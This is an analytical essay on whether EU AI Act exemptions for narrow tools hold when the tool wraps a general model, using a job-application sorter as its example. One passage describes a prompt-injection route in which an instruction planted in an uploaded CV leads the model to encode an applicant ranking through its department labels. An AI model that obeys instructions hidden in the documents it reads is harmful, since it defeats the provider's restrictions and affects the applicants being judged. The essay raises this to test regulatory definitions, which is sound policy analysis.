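# Can Exemptions for Narrow AI Hold When the Tool Runs on a General Model?

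## How a general model becomes a narrow product, and why law exempts narrow AI

Many laws on artificial intelligence exempt products that do one limited task. An exemption frees a product or model from duties that would otherwise apply, such as testing, record-keeping or human oversight. Legislators usually grant this one because they think a narrow product cannot cause the harm that worries them, or is unlikely to. That reasoning suits software that can do only one thing, but many firms now build single-task products by packaging a general model for one job. A general model is one that its developer has trained on broad data and that can do many distinct tasks. The EU legal term is "general-purpose AI model", and the older research term is "foundation model". A narrow tool is a product that a firm offers for one task or a small set of tasks, whatever model runs inside it.

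### From general model to narrow tool

Until recently, a firm that wanted software for one task trained a model for that task alone. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer collects example inputs with the right answers, trains a model to reproduce those answers, and hopes that it will also get new cases right. COMPAS, an older and simpler program that dozens of public bodies bought to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, also can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) explains that COMPAS is mainly a statistical regression, which turns six variables about a person into a general risk score.

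A general model is trained differently. For a language model, the developer hides words in an enormous body of text and trains the model to fill them in. Wang and colleagues explain that to do this well for arbitrary sentences, the model has to build an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks that nobody trained it on. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and train it further.

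Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A firm that sells recruitment software therefore normally rents access to someone else's model or downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights).

The firm then has to turn the model into a product. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI has combined several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The wrapper is everything a maker puts around a general model to sell it for one task. It usually contains a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's input. A filter may check inputs and outputs and block some of them. The interface limits what a user can send, for example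 to free text or only a file upload. Many products also have a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, search or repeated attempts. The scaffold tends to widen what the product can do, while the other parts narrow it. Contract terms are also part of the wrapper, but they bind the customer and don't change the software.

None of this changes the model's weights, but fine-tuning does. The maker trains the existing model further on a smaller, usually specialised set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. A small amount of data can be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model had generated. Fine-tuning doesn't require the maker to know how the developer built the model, or the developer to know what the maker wants it for.

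### Three ways to build the same product

Suppose a software firm sells employers a tool that sorts job applications. In EU terms, the software firm is the provider, the party that puts the system on the market under its own name, and the employer is the deployer, the party that uses it professionally. In its brochure, the firm advertises the tool only for filing each incoming application under engineering, sales, finance, operations or "other". These labels name departments and do not assess the applicant. This matters in the EU because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exempt a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database but place a tool that ranks candidates in the high-risk category, which carries the heaviest duties for systems that firms may lawfully sell.

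Build A runs on the provider's server. When a recruiter uploads an application, the provider's software puts the system prompt in front of it, sends both to a general model, and gets back one of the five labels. Nothing else can reach the recruiter. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* describes a ready-made feature for this kind of restriction. It holds the model's answers to a format the developer has written in advance, which can include a closed list of allowed values. According to the guide, the model may still refuse for safety reasons or break off at a length limit, and the provider's software has to catch both cases.

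Build A restricts output so tightly because the model must choose from a closed list of labels. A fixed format alone would restrict it much less. One of OpenAI's own examples, a maths tutor, has a field for an "explanation" of each step, which can hold any text. If the provider added a "reason" box beside the five labels, so that recruiters could see why an application went to finance, the system could output free text again.

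Build B is a chat window. The recruiter pastes in one or more applications and types a request. The provider has placed a system prompt before that request, which says something like "sort applications into the five departments and decline anything else." Such prompts can be very short (one of OpenAI's samples consists of "Extract the event information."). The model receives both the provider's instruction and the recruiter's request as text, and it answers in text. A recruiter can therefore at least ask Build B which of ten applicants looks strongest. Build A has no place to type that question and no label that would answer it.

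Build C runs on the employer's machines. The provider downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on a few thousand applications that people have already filed correctly, and installs the result there, so the employer holds the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot recall open-weight models after release, and users can more easily remove their safeguards and run them where nobody is monitoring. The provider of Build C has much the same lack of control over the copy it gives the employer. Wang and colleagues classify a general model as general even after it has been fine-tuned for a prediction task, but that classification doesn't settle how much of the original ability survives the training, which has to be tested by experiment.

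### Why legislators exempt narrow products

The law exempts narrow AI mainly because it poses less risk. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, treats hiring as an area where AI systems are high-risk, but Article 6 exempts a system "intended to perform a narrow procedural task" (text from ai-act-law.eu). The legislators explain in Recital 53, part of the Act's preamble, that such tasks are narrow enough to pose only limited risks, and that using the system in a sensitive area does not increase those risks. Their examples include sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicates among a large number of applications. The reasoning is that harm in hiring comes from decisions about people, so a tool that doesn't affect the substance of a decision can do little damage.

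The exemption depends on the task being minor as well as narrow. COMPAS was a very narrow tool, yet Boine and Rolnick recount that it produced more false predictions of reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants in similar situations.

Exemptions also limit compliance costs. The European Commission says its short list of high-risk uses keeps the rules proportionate and avoids unnecessary burdens for most AI systems in the areas concerned. Without an exemption, a firm whose product files CVs would have to carry out the same kind of risk management as a firm whose product rejects candidates. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending regulation available in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, reduces the burden further by simplifying documentation for smaller firms and postponing the high-risk duties. For hiring and the other listed uses, those duties now start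 on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

Legislators also want firms to know which rules apply to them. A provider has to classify its system before the first sale, because a high-risk system must meet the requirements from the moment it enters the market. At that point the provider has a design and documents but no users, so an exemption it can check against those documents is very useful. To help with this, the legislators promised a comprehensive list of practical examples, and the European Commission says one aim of the draft guidelines it published in May 2026 is to have the rules applied uniformly.

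Part of the explanation is historical. Boine and Rolnick trace the Act's reliance on intended purpose to product safety law, and argue that this approach suited the AI its drafters had in mind, which was statistical software like COMPAS. A description of such software's purpose covers nearly everything it can do. The Commission set out the approach in a white paper in February 2020. GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, appeared that June, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act, but the proposal kept the approach. The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general models during the negotiations that followed, according to the European Parliament's briefing, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made that work urgent.

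### Four tests an exemption can use

Any exemption needs a test of which products qualify. Legislators can choose from four kinds of test, and each requires the regulator to examine different evidence.

A test of stated purpose classifies a system by what its provider has written in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The EU term for this is intended purpose, and the European Commission calls it "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under the listed high-risk uses. The test can be applied before anyone has used the product. There is also a respectable argument for it. Wang and colleagues point out that one general model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with programming, and that the worries in each case (unsuitable content, leaked client information, security holes) have little in common. They conclude that rules should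 generally follow the application and its consequences. But the provider writes the statement of purpose, which is only evidence of the application.

Regulators can instead look at what the product can do. The AI Act defines a general model this way, by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The European Parliament summarises the Act as regulating systems by risk and general models by capability, so a system and the model inside it are regulated on different grounds. Evidence of capability comes from testing, which Wang and colleagues consider much harder for general models because there is no single task with known right answers to grade them on.

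An exemption can depend on what the product does in operation. Under the AI Act, a hiring tool that would otherwise be exempt loses the exemption if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, reliability or behaviour. Logs and audits give the best evidence of what a product does, but they accumulate only after it has gone into use.

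The last kind of test uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Several laws set compute thresholds. The figure is objective and easy to verify, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but it is a poor proxy for harm because a misinformation bot trained with little compute falls below the threshold, while a harmless climate model may exceed it. Companies can also work around technical criteria. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained commercially similar plants outside the rules. Tests of purpose have a similar weakness. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how firms could present commercial work as research to fit the AI Act's exemption for scientific research and development.

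The tests can give very different results for the three builds of the job-application sorter. A test based on the brochure will treat the builds alike if all three have the same brochure. So will a compute test, if all three start from the same model and Build C's fine-tuning adds little compute. A capability test may separate them, depending on whether the tester uses the product's interface or examines the model behind it. A test of actual conduct could even separate two customers of Build B, if one uses it to file applications and the other asks it for a ranking.

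### The argument against narrow exemptions

The case against exempting narrow tools that run on general models has four premises:

1. What justifies a narrow exemption is that exempt products cannot cause the harms the rule targets, or are unlikely to.
2. A general model that a firm sells for one task keeps abilities beyond that task.
3. Some user, deployer or later owner can reach those abilities cheaply.
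4. The legal test does not register this.

Therefore the exemption covers products for which its justification fails.

A defender of the exemption can dispute the first premise, which is a claim about legislators' reasons. Somebody who values the exemption mainly for its low cost and predictability could accept the other three premises and still want to keep it. If the justification is that exempt products cannot cause the harm, one convincing demonstration to the contrary defeats it, but if it is only that they are unlikely to, the critic has to show how often they would. For instance, the critic might have to show that recruiters with Build B would really use it to rank people, when they could put the same question to any public chatbot.

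The second premise is technical, and it should count only abilities that bear on the harm the rule targets. If a tool that sorts job applications could also rank the applicants, that is an objection to exempting it from a rule about hiring, whereas an ability to write sonnets would not be.

Whether the third premise holds depends on who is trying and what "cheaply" means. An applicant can influence the tool only through the text of a CV, while a recruiter using Build B has a chat window. The employer's technical staff in Build C have the weights, and so does anyone who later acquires the machines. Each of them would need a different amount of effort, data or access.

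Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how the particular law is read, and the answer may vary with the kind of test and the drafting. The argument could therefore succeed against one exemption but not another, or for Build B but not Build A.

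## What it means for a product to have a capability

The second and third premises of the argument against narrow exemptions are claims about what a product can do. For example, people may disagree about whether a tool that sorts job applications can rank the applicants. The provider of Build A may say it can't, because its screen has only ever shown a department label. A critic may say it can, because the general model inside would rank the same ten people if somebody asked it directly. The two may agree on all the facts but mean different things by "can", so an exemption that depends on capability has to specify which meaning counts.

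### Capability as measured performance

The simplest definition of a capability considers only behaviour. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. One failed item proves little, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) expresses much the same idea as a formula. The tester chooses a set of tasks q and a set of prompts p, and gives the model M a score, m(M; q, p), on each combination. The model has the capability if its average score stays clearly above a baseline τ and small changes of wording make little difference.

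The result depends on which prompts go into the average. If the tester always leaves the provider's system prompt in place, Build B might decline every request for a ranking and score zero. A model can score zero whether the capability is latent or absent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which the model needs further training to acquire.

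A definition of capability can also include a computing budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within such a budget. A task counts as reliably solvable if that probability is above a chosen threshold, and as out of reach if it is near zero. The budget matters because a larger one allows more attempts. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, fifty attempts have a more than 99 percent chance of producing at least one success. Repeated attempts are much more useful to somebody who can recognise a good answer among them than to a user who sees a single reply.

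### The conditional analysis

Since the early twentieth century, philosophers have often analysed human abilities with a conditional: a person can do X if she would do X were she to try. A sleeping pianist can play the piano in this sense. The machine-learning version is that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and settings for choosing words, it reliably succeeds at X across many test cases when it tries. A model counts as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at X, which implies nothing about whether the model has a mind.

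A tester can change the input to check whether a model is ranking applicants by merit. Suppose the model's ranking of ten applicants matches an experienced recruiter's. The tester adds five years of relevant experience to the weakest CV and, in a separate test, shuffles the order in which the files are uploaded. If only the first change alters the ranking, merit is a good explanation for the match. If the model just listed people in upload order, the match was a coincidence and isn't evidence that it can rank applicants.

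The tester runs many cases under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that are not aimed at X, including refusals, and measures success among the rest. Say Build B declines 95 of 100 requests for a ranking and ranks well in the other five. Its performance score is 5 percent, but on the conditional analysis it succeeded in five attempts out of five. Five attempts are weak evidence, so the tester should look for a prompt that produces more. On this analysis, a developer can train a model to refuse and leave the ability intact, because the training makes attempts rarer without making them worse.

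If training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt a ranking, "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, yet most people would say that the model can't rank. Philosophers have met the same problem with people who would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. One fix is to require that some action that would lead to the result is actually available. For a language model, this means a real probability of producing text that amounts to such an action. A model certain to refuse every such request would then lack the ability. I think an exemption needs this requirement, because otherwise no amount of training could make a product narrow.

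### Why the model's ability need not be the system's

None of these definitions specifies what has the ability. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that most regulatory definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's environment, but by 2024 it described a model as the core component that turns inputs into outputs. The paper proposes a clearer distinction for neural networks, in which the model is the trained parameters and architecture, and the system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On that definition, Build A's label list and system prompt belong to the system.

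A system can do less or more than its model. If a filter caught every ranking before it reached the screen, the system would lack the ability to rank even though the model still had it. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, give the example of a model with no skill at cyberattacks that gains some because its system prompt contains the documentation for attack software. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, makes the same point about scaffolds and the computing power that runs a system. A regulator who tests only the model can therefore overestimate or underestimate what the system can do.

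The boundary also affects who is responsible. Sun and colleagues recount the AlienChat case, in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added brought out the behaviour. An Italian case shows the limits of fixing a problem at the system level. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may have remained inside the model.

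EU legislators rely on this distinction in recital 100 of the AI Act. A system that contains a general model is itself general-purpose if the integration leaves the system with the capability to serve a variety of purposes. The binding definition, in Article 3(66), is similar. Because the recital concerns the system's capability and Article 3(63) concerns the model's, a system can contain a general model without being general-purpose, as seems to be the case with Build A. Build B is harder to classify. If recruiters can get the chat window to draft rejection letters and summarise contracts, it serves several purposes, however it is marketed. But the recital does not specify whether to judge that capability from ordinary requests or from determined attempts to get round the prompt.

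### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues, who wrote their framework at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, offer vocabulary for this gap. They call the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has at its disposal its "available affordances". Internet access is one, and guardrails take some away. They then define three sets of behaviours:

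- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with its present affordances. A system without an internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing the web.
- Reachable capabilities add whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it is. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers but, with web access, find an online calculator.

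They treat a tendency to refuse as a separate category, called a propensity. If a model refuses to write abuse but does so after a user tricks it, it had the capability all along.

Sharkey and colleagues count the system prompt as part of the system, so a provider who rewrites it creates a system with different absolute capabilities. The conditional analysis instead treats the prompt as a background condition that a tester may vary freely. The provider of the job-application tool could therefore say truthfully that "the system" lacks an ability that a tester has just shown in "the model", even if the two differ only in their prompts.

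### An expert who says yes or no, and a locked feature

Suppose a recruitment expert may answer only yes or no. If a tester asks her for a written ranking of ten applicants, she scores zero. But an employer who can choose the questions can ask "Is the first applicant stronger than the second?" and, with well-chosen comparisons, get the full ranking from at most 22 answers. If the employer may ask only whether an application belongs in sales, her answers reveal nothing about merit. The expert knows the same amount in all three cases, so her absolute capability doesn't change, but what the employer can get from her depends on which questions are allowed.

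Build A restricts both the question and the answers. Its weak point is that the model reads the application, which could contain instructions. A recruiter could upload a file containing two CVs and a line telling the model to answer "sales" if the first applicant is stronger and "finance" if the second is. Whether a model would follow that line needs testing, but the short list of labels does not rule it out.

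For the second case, suppose a seller ships an employer a filing tool with a finished screen for ranking applicants, locked behind a password. While only the seller has the password, only the seller can rank applicants with the tool. Then the seller emails the password to the employer. The software and its absolute capability haven't changed, but the employer can now rank applicants in seconds. If the employer could have guessed the password in an afternoon, the feature would have been available to them all along for an afternoon's work.

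"The product can rank applicants" is therefore incomplete. A fuller statement would name an actor and a limit on effort, data or money, and say that a latent capability is reachable if that actor, starting from the access the product gives, can get reliable results within that limit. Sharkey and colleagues use "reachable" differently, to describe what a system could come to do by gaining affordances, while an exemption also has to deal with people who alter the product or extract its parts.

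The table applies each reading to ranking applicants, except in the recital 100 row, which concerns the range of purposes. The table assumes that the general model ranks competently when unrestricted, that none of the builds has web access or other tools, and that Build C normally displays only a department.

| Reading | Build A: fixed labels | Build B: chat window | Build C: weights on the employer's machines |
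|---|---|---|---|
| Measured performance of the product | No | Depends on how often it complies | No, in normal use |
| Conditional analysis of the model | Yes | Yes | Unknown: fine-tuning has made a new model, which needs its own test |
| Absolute capability | Yes, given a way to ask and a way to answer | Yes | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Contextual capability | No, unless a planted instruction works | Yes, if some request gets a ranking | Only if the ability survived and the interface lets it through |
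| Reachable by the system itself | Adds nothing without tools | Adds nothing without tools | Adds nothing without tools |
| Recital 100: a variety of purposes | Probably not | Yes, if it serves unrelated requests | Depends on whether one judges the interface or what the weights allow |
| Reachable for a person, at a cost | Provider: minutes of editing. Recruiter: a planted instruction, if it works | Recruiter: a typed request, perhaps reworded several times | Technical staff: a new prompt, or further training |

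A usable legal test has to specify whose actions count and how much effort they may take. If the provider's actions counted, Build A would fail, and so would almost every product on a rented general model, because the provider can always rewrite the wrapper. If only the actions of a recruiter using the normal interface counted, Build C would pass even if the employer's technical staff could get it to rank people the same day. Without a limit on effort, hardly anything would be narrow, since most neural networks can be adapted to another task with enough retraining. For Build C, the computing power needed to restore the ability is a reasonable measure of effort. If very little is needed, that is also indirect evidence that the original model had the ability.

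Naming the two also makes testing more manageable. Sharkey and colleagues warn that behavioural tests can show that a system has an ability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. No provider could prove that nobody will ever get a ranking out of Build B, but a tester can give twenty recruiters an hour each with the product and count how many get one.

### What existing laws define

Few legal texts are this specific. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI. It excludes the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. Of these texts, 58 percent do not define general-purpose AI or any equivalent term. The share is higher among the binding texts, 15 of 20 of which impose obligations without defining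 the class.

The other texts contain 52 definitions, and just over two thirds of them omit the capacity to perform a variety of tasks and instead describe breadth by listing types of content. Such a definition gives no clear answer for Build A, whose output is one of five labels. A regulator who looks at the system may conclude that it doesn't generate content, while one who looks at the model will find that it can write almost anything. The wording often doesn't specify which to examine. Half of the definitions describe a model, only four describe a system in the EU sense, and most of the rest mix the two or refer vaguely to "AI" or "technology". Schwab and colleagues chose their jurisdictions deliberately, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

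They found a similar preference in outright bans. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. Yet none of the 127 states how much capability would trigger the ban.

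## When a model counts as general-purpose in law

The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models, and their providers have duties separate from those of whoever builds a product on the model. A job-application sorter could therefore be exempt even though the model inside it is not. How much this separation helps depends on which models the definition covers, who counts as the provider after someone modifies the model, and what the provider has to do.

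### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act covers a model that "displays significant generality". The Act doesn't define generality, but the legislators gave a rough guide in Recital 98. A model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (essentially its weights) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", which includes training language models to predict hidden words. The legislators give large generative models as a typical example in Recital 99, because they produce content flexibly enough to suit many tasks.

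The model must also be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This is a test of ability, so a model currently used only to file CVs can still qualify. "Competently" excludes tasks that the model can attempt but does badly. The Act has no method for counting tasks, though, so ranking applicants, drafting rejection letters and summarising contracts might count as three distinct tasks or as the single task of producing text.

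The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Recital 97 lists some of these ways, including software libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies. The phrase is mainly about channels of supply, but it also means that a narrow label does not change the model's class. If a firm sells a general model only as part of a filing tool and advertises it only for filing, the model still counts as general-purpose because its abilities are the same.

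The rest of the definition causes less trouble. It covers only models that other firms can integrate into a variety of systems, and it excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

### The Commission's test: compute and type of output

A developer can't easily tell from this wording whether its model is in the class. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible and offer an "indicative criterion" instead. Under this criterion, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP of compute and it can generate either language (as text or speech) or images or video from text.

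The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but likes that it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate. It based the threshold on eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A draft from April 2025 had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its smaller reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the two versions, notes that crossing the threshold created a legal presumption in the draft, but the final text no longer mentions one. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had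 identified at least 201 models that used enough compute to meet the higher threshold.

The output condition rests on the Commission's view that no other type of output gives a model as wide a range of abilities as language does. A model that generates text or speech can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

Because the criterion can misclassify models, the Commission allows exceptions. A model below the compute threshold is still general-purpose if it can in fact perform a wide range of tasks, and a model above it is excluded if it can do only a few. The Commission's example of an excluded model is one trained specifically to transcribe speech, using 10²⁴ FLOP. The model generates text and exceeds the threshold tenfold, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. The same goes for models that can only read text aloud, sharpen images or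 compose music.

This exception doesn't cover a transcription app that runs on a general model, even if the app looks the same and has the same price as one that runs on a narrow model. The exception depends on what the model can do, and the general model can also answer questions and write letters. Latent abilities therefore do matter in EU law at the level of the model, contrary to the fourth premise of the argument against narrow exemptions. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. Its powers to enforce these duties, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026.

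The Act itself sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and is classified as a model with systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results. It can't avoid this classification by pointing to safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the Commission considers that a model with mitigations still poses the risk and needs continuous assessment.

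### Who becomes the provider after fine-tuning

The maker of Build C downloads somebody else's model and changes its weights. The AI Act doesn't specify when such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as the indicator, and sets the threshold for the modification at one third of the compute used to train the original model.

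For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that the model processes during training). Take an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
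- One third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The fine-tuning is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000, and Build C would probably need even less compute. If the firm trains once on 5,000 applications of about 1,000 tokens each, it uses 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of what would make it a provider. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so under the rule the firm becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. A third is 5 trillion tokens here, and no recruitment software firm has anywhere near that much CV text.

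If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. For the 8-billion-parameter model, even the lower threshold is equivalent to training on about 700 billion tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet its criterion at present and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

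The original provider therefore usually keeps the duties for the model, and the maker of the wrapper takes on none of them. In Builds A and B the maker hasn't trained anything, but it is still the provider of the system and has whatever duties the Act attaches to that role. However, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution and use, and another firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider. The one-third rule also doesn't help a developer who specialises its own general model, because the Commission counts everything the developer does after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

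The duties that remain with the original provider are fairly light. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The first two duties do not apply if the model has a genuinely free and open-source licence and poses no systemic risk. None of the four requires checking whether the model ranks job applicants fairly. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce risks, but only those that could affect the EU market or society on a large scale, and the 8-billion-parameter model is far below the 10²⁵ threshold. Legally recognising that the sorter contains a general model therefore does little about the harm that the hiring rules target.

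### Hacker and Holweg's criticism

In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), the lawyer Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg argue that compute alone is the wrong test for modifications, for two reasons. A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly, so the size of the training run is a poor guide to the change in risk. Some modifications also use no training compute, so a measure in FLOP would miss them. For example, a firm can give the model a new system prompt, or connect it to a store of documents from which the software retrieves passages to add to each request.

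They illustrate the gap with a firm that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If the Act's model duties apply only to original providers, the firm has none. The original provider hasn't done the fine-tuning and often won't know about it. The rules for deployers of high-risk systems don't apply either, because a chatbot isn't a high-risk system, even if its output is hateful. Nobody would have to evaluate the new model for safety. The one-third rule leaves much the same gap, since a firm could fine-tune a model on a lot of hate speech using far less than a third of the original compute.

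Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification. Exceeding the threshold or failing the scan could make the modifier a provider. A firm that connects a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, while one that connects it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency might not. They considered requiring every modifier to prove through thorough testing that the risk profile hadn't changed, but judged this too heavy a burden for small firms.

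Hacker and Holweg were responding to the Commission's April 2025 draft guidelines, and the Commission has since moved towards their view on one point. The draft gave models that can only write code as an example of narrow models. Hacker and Holweg objected that code runs in finance, medicine, defence and nearly every other sector, so a model that writes it is general in effect. They also argued that making one developer act is cheaper than making a thousand customers do so. The final guidelines count code as text and omit the coding example.

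The final text is also weaker than the draft because its section on modifiers contains only the one-third test. The draft had a further rule, which Hacker and Holweg approved of, that made a modifier the provider if its training first took a model's combined total over 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another firm adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the second firm would have become the provider under the draft rule, but it is below the one-third threshold in the final text.

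The consequence scan would restore some of the uncertainty that the compute threshold removes, and the firm doing the scan has an interest in finding nothing. More importantly for narrow tools, Hacker and Holweg's test covers only risk that a modification adds. The model could already rank applicants before the sorter's maker modified it, so a scan of the modification could find no added risk. Hacker and Holweg themselves say that customising a chatbot to evaluate CVs would probably make its builder the provider of a high-risk system, not of a model. Their proposal would cover Build C if, for instance, its training data introduced a bias against some group, but not if the maker merely failed to remove an ability the model already had.

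### ESM3, a broad model in one field

The Commission's criterion can also exclude a model with wide abilities because of the kind of output the model produces. ESM3 is a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function, and the model predicts the missing parts. Researchers can use this to design new proteins and to test thousands of variants by computer before making any. The models have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, but the company offers the other two only through an interface with safety filters.

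Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU should regulate models like ESM3 as it regulates the most advanced language models. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They also find support in the Act's text for treating ESM3 as general. The model has more than the billion parameters mentioned in Recital 98, it performs several kinds of protein task with little retraining, and other software can build on its predictions. Recital 110 lists lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. Annex XIII, which sets out criteria for designating models with systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output.

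But Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines exclude ESM3 because it doesn't generate language in the ordinary sense. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose. They therefore want the Commission to read "generality" broadly enough to include ESM3, designate it, and preferably revise the guidelines soon afterwards. They also discuss amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls.

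Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* offers a shorter route by counting protein sequences as language. The largest ESM3 model would then already meet the criterion. The guidelines give this reading some support, since they count code as text even though people don't speak it. However, the Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that explanation fits proteins badly. The article's fallback, which doesn't depend on what "language" means, is the exception for models that are general despite not meeting the criterion.

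That exception matters even more for the small, downloadable model, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most. This model seems to fail the compute condition as well as the language condition. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens for it, and multiplying six by those two numbers gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the Commission's line. They credit the model with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the line, but *ESM3*, the announcement by its developer Biohub, gives a figure of over 10²⁴ for the model with 98 billion parameters.

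One objection to designation is that current biological tools, though very capable, are unlikely to increase real-world risk much. Qureshi and colleagues report that Peppin and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and added that few robust models of the risk exist. Qureshi and colleagues respond that making several steps of an attack easier raises the attacker's chance of success even if no single step decides the outcome. They acknowledge that their own ratings are subjective and that they haven't tested them by measurement.

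A better reply is that ESM3 is dangerous but that the danger doesn't make it general. ESM3's listed tasks all involve proteins: generating sequences, predicting structures, finding a sequence that folds into a given shape, describing a protein's function, and improving a design in rounds. The Commission excludes large models that can only simulate weather or physical systems. If variety within one science were enough to make a model general, one that forecasts storms, rainfall and air quality might also count. Annex XIII doesn't settle the matter, since a general model can also handle biological sequences. Hacker and Holweg's argument about code applies to ESM3 only partly, because protein design is used in far fewer sectors than software.

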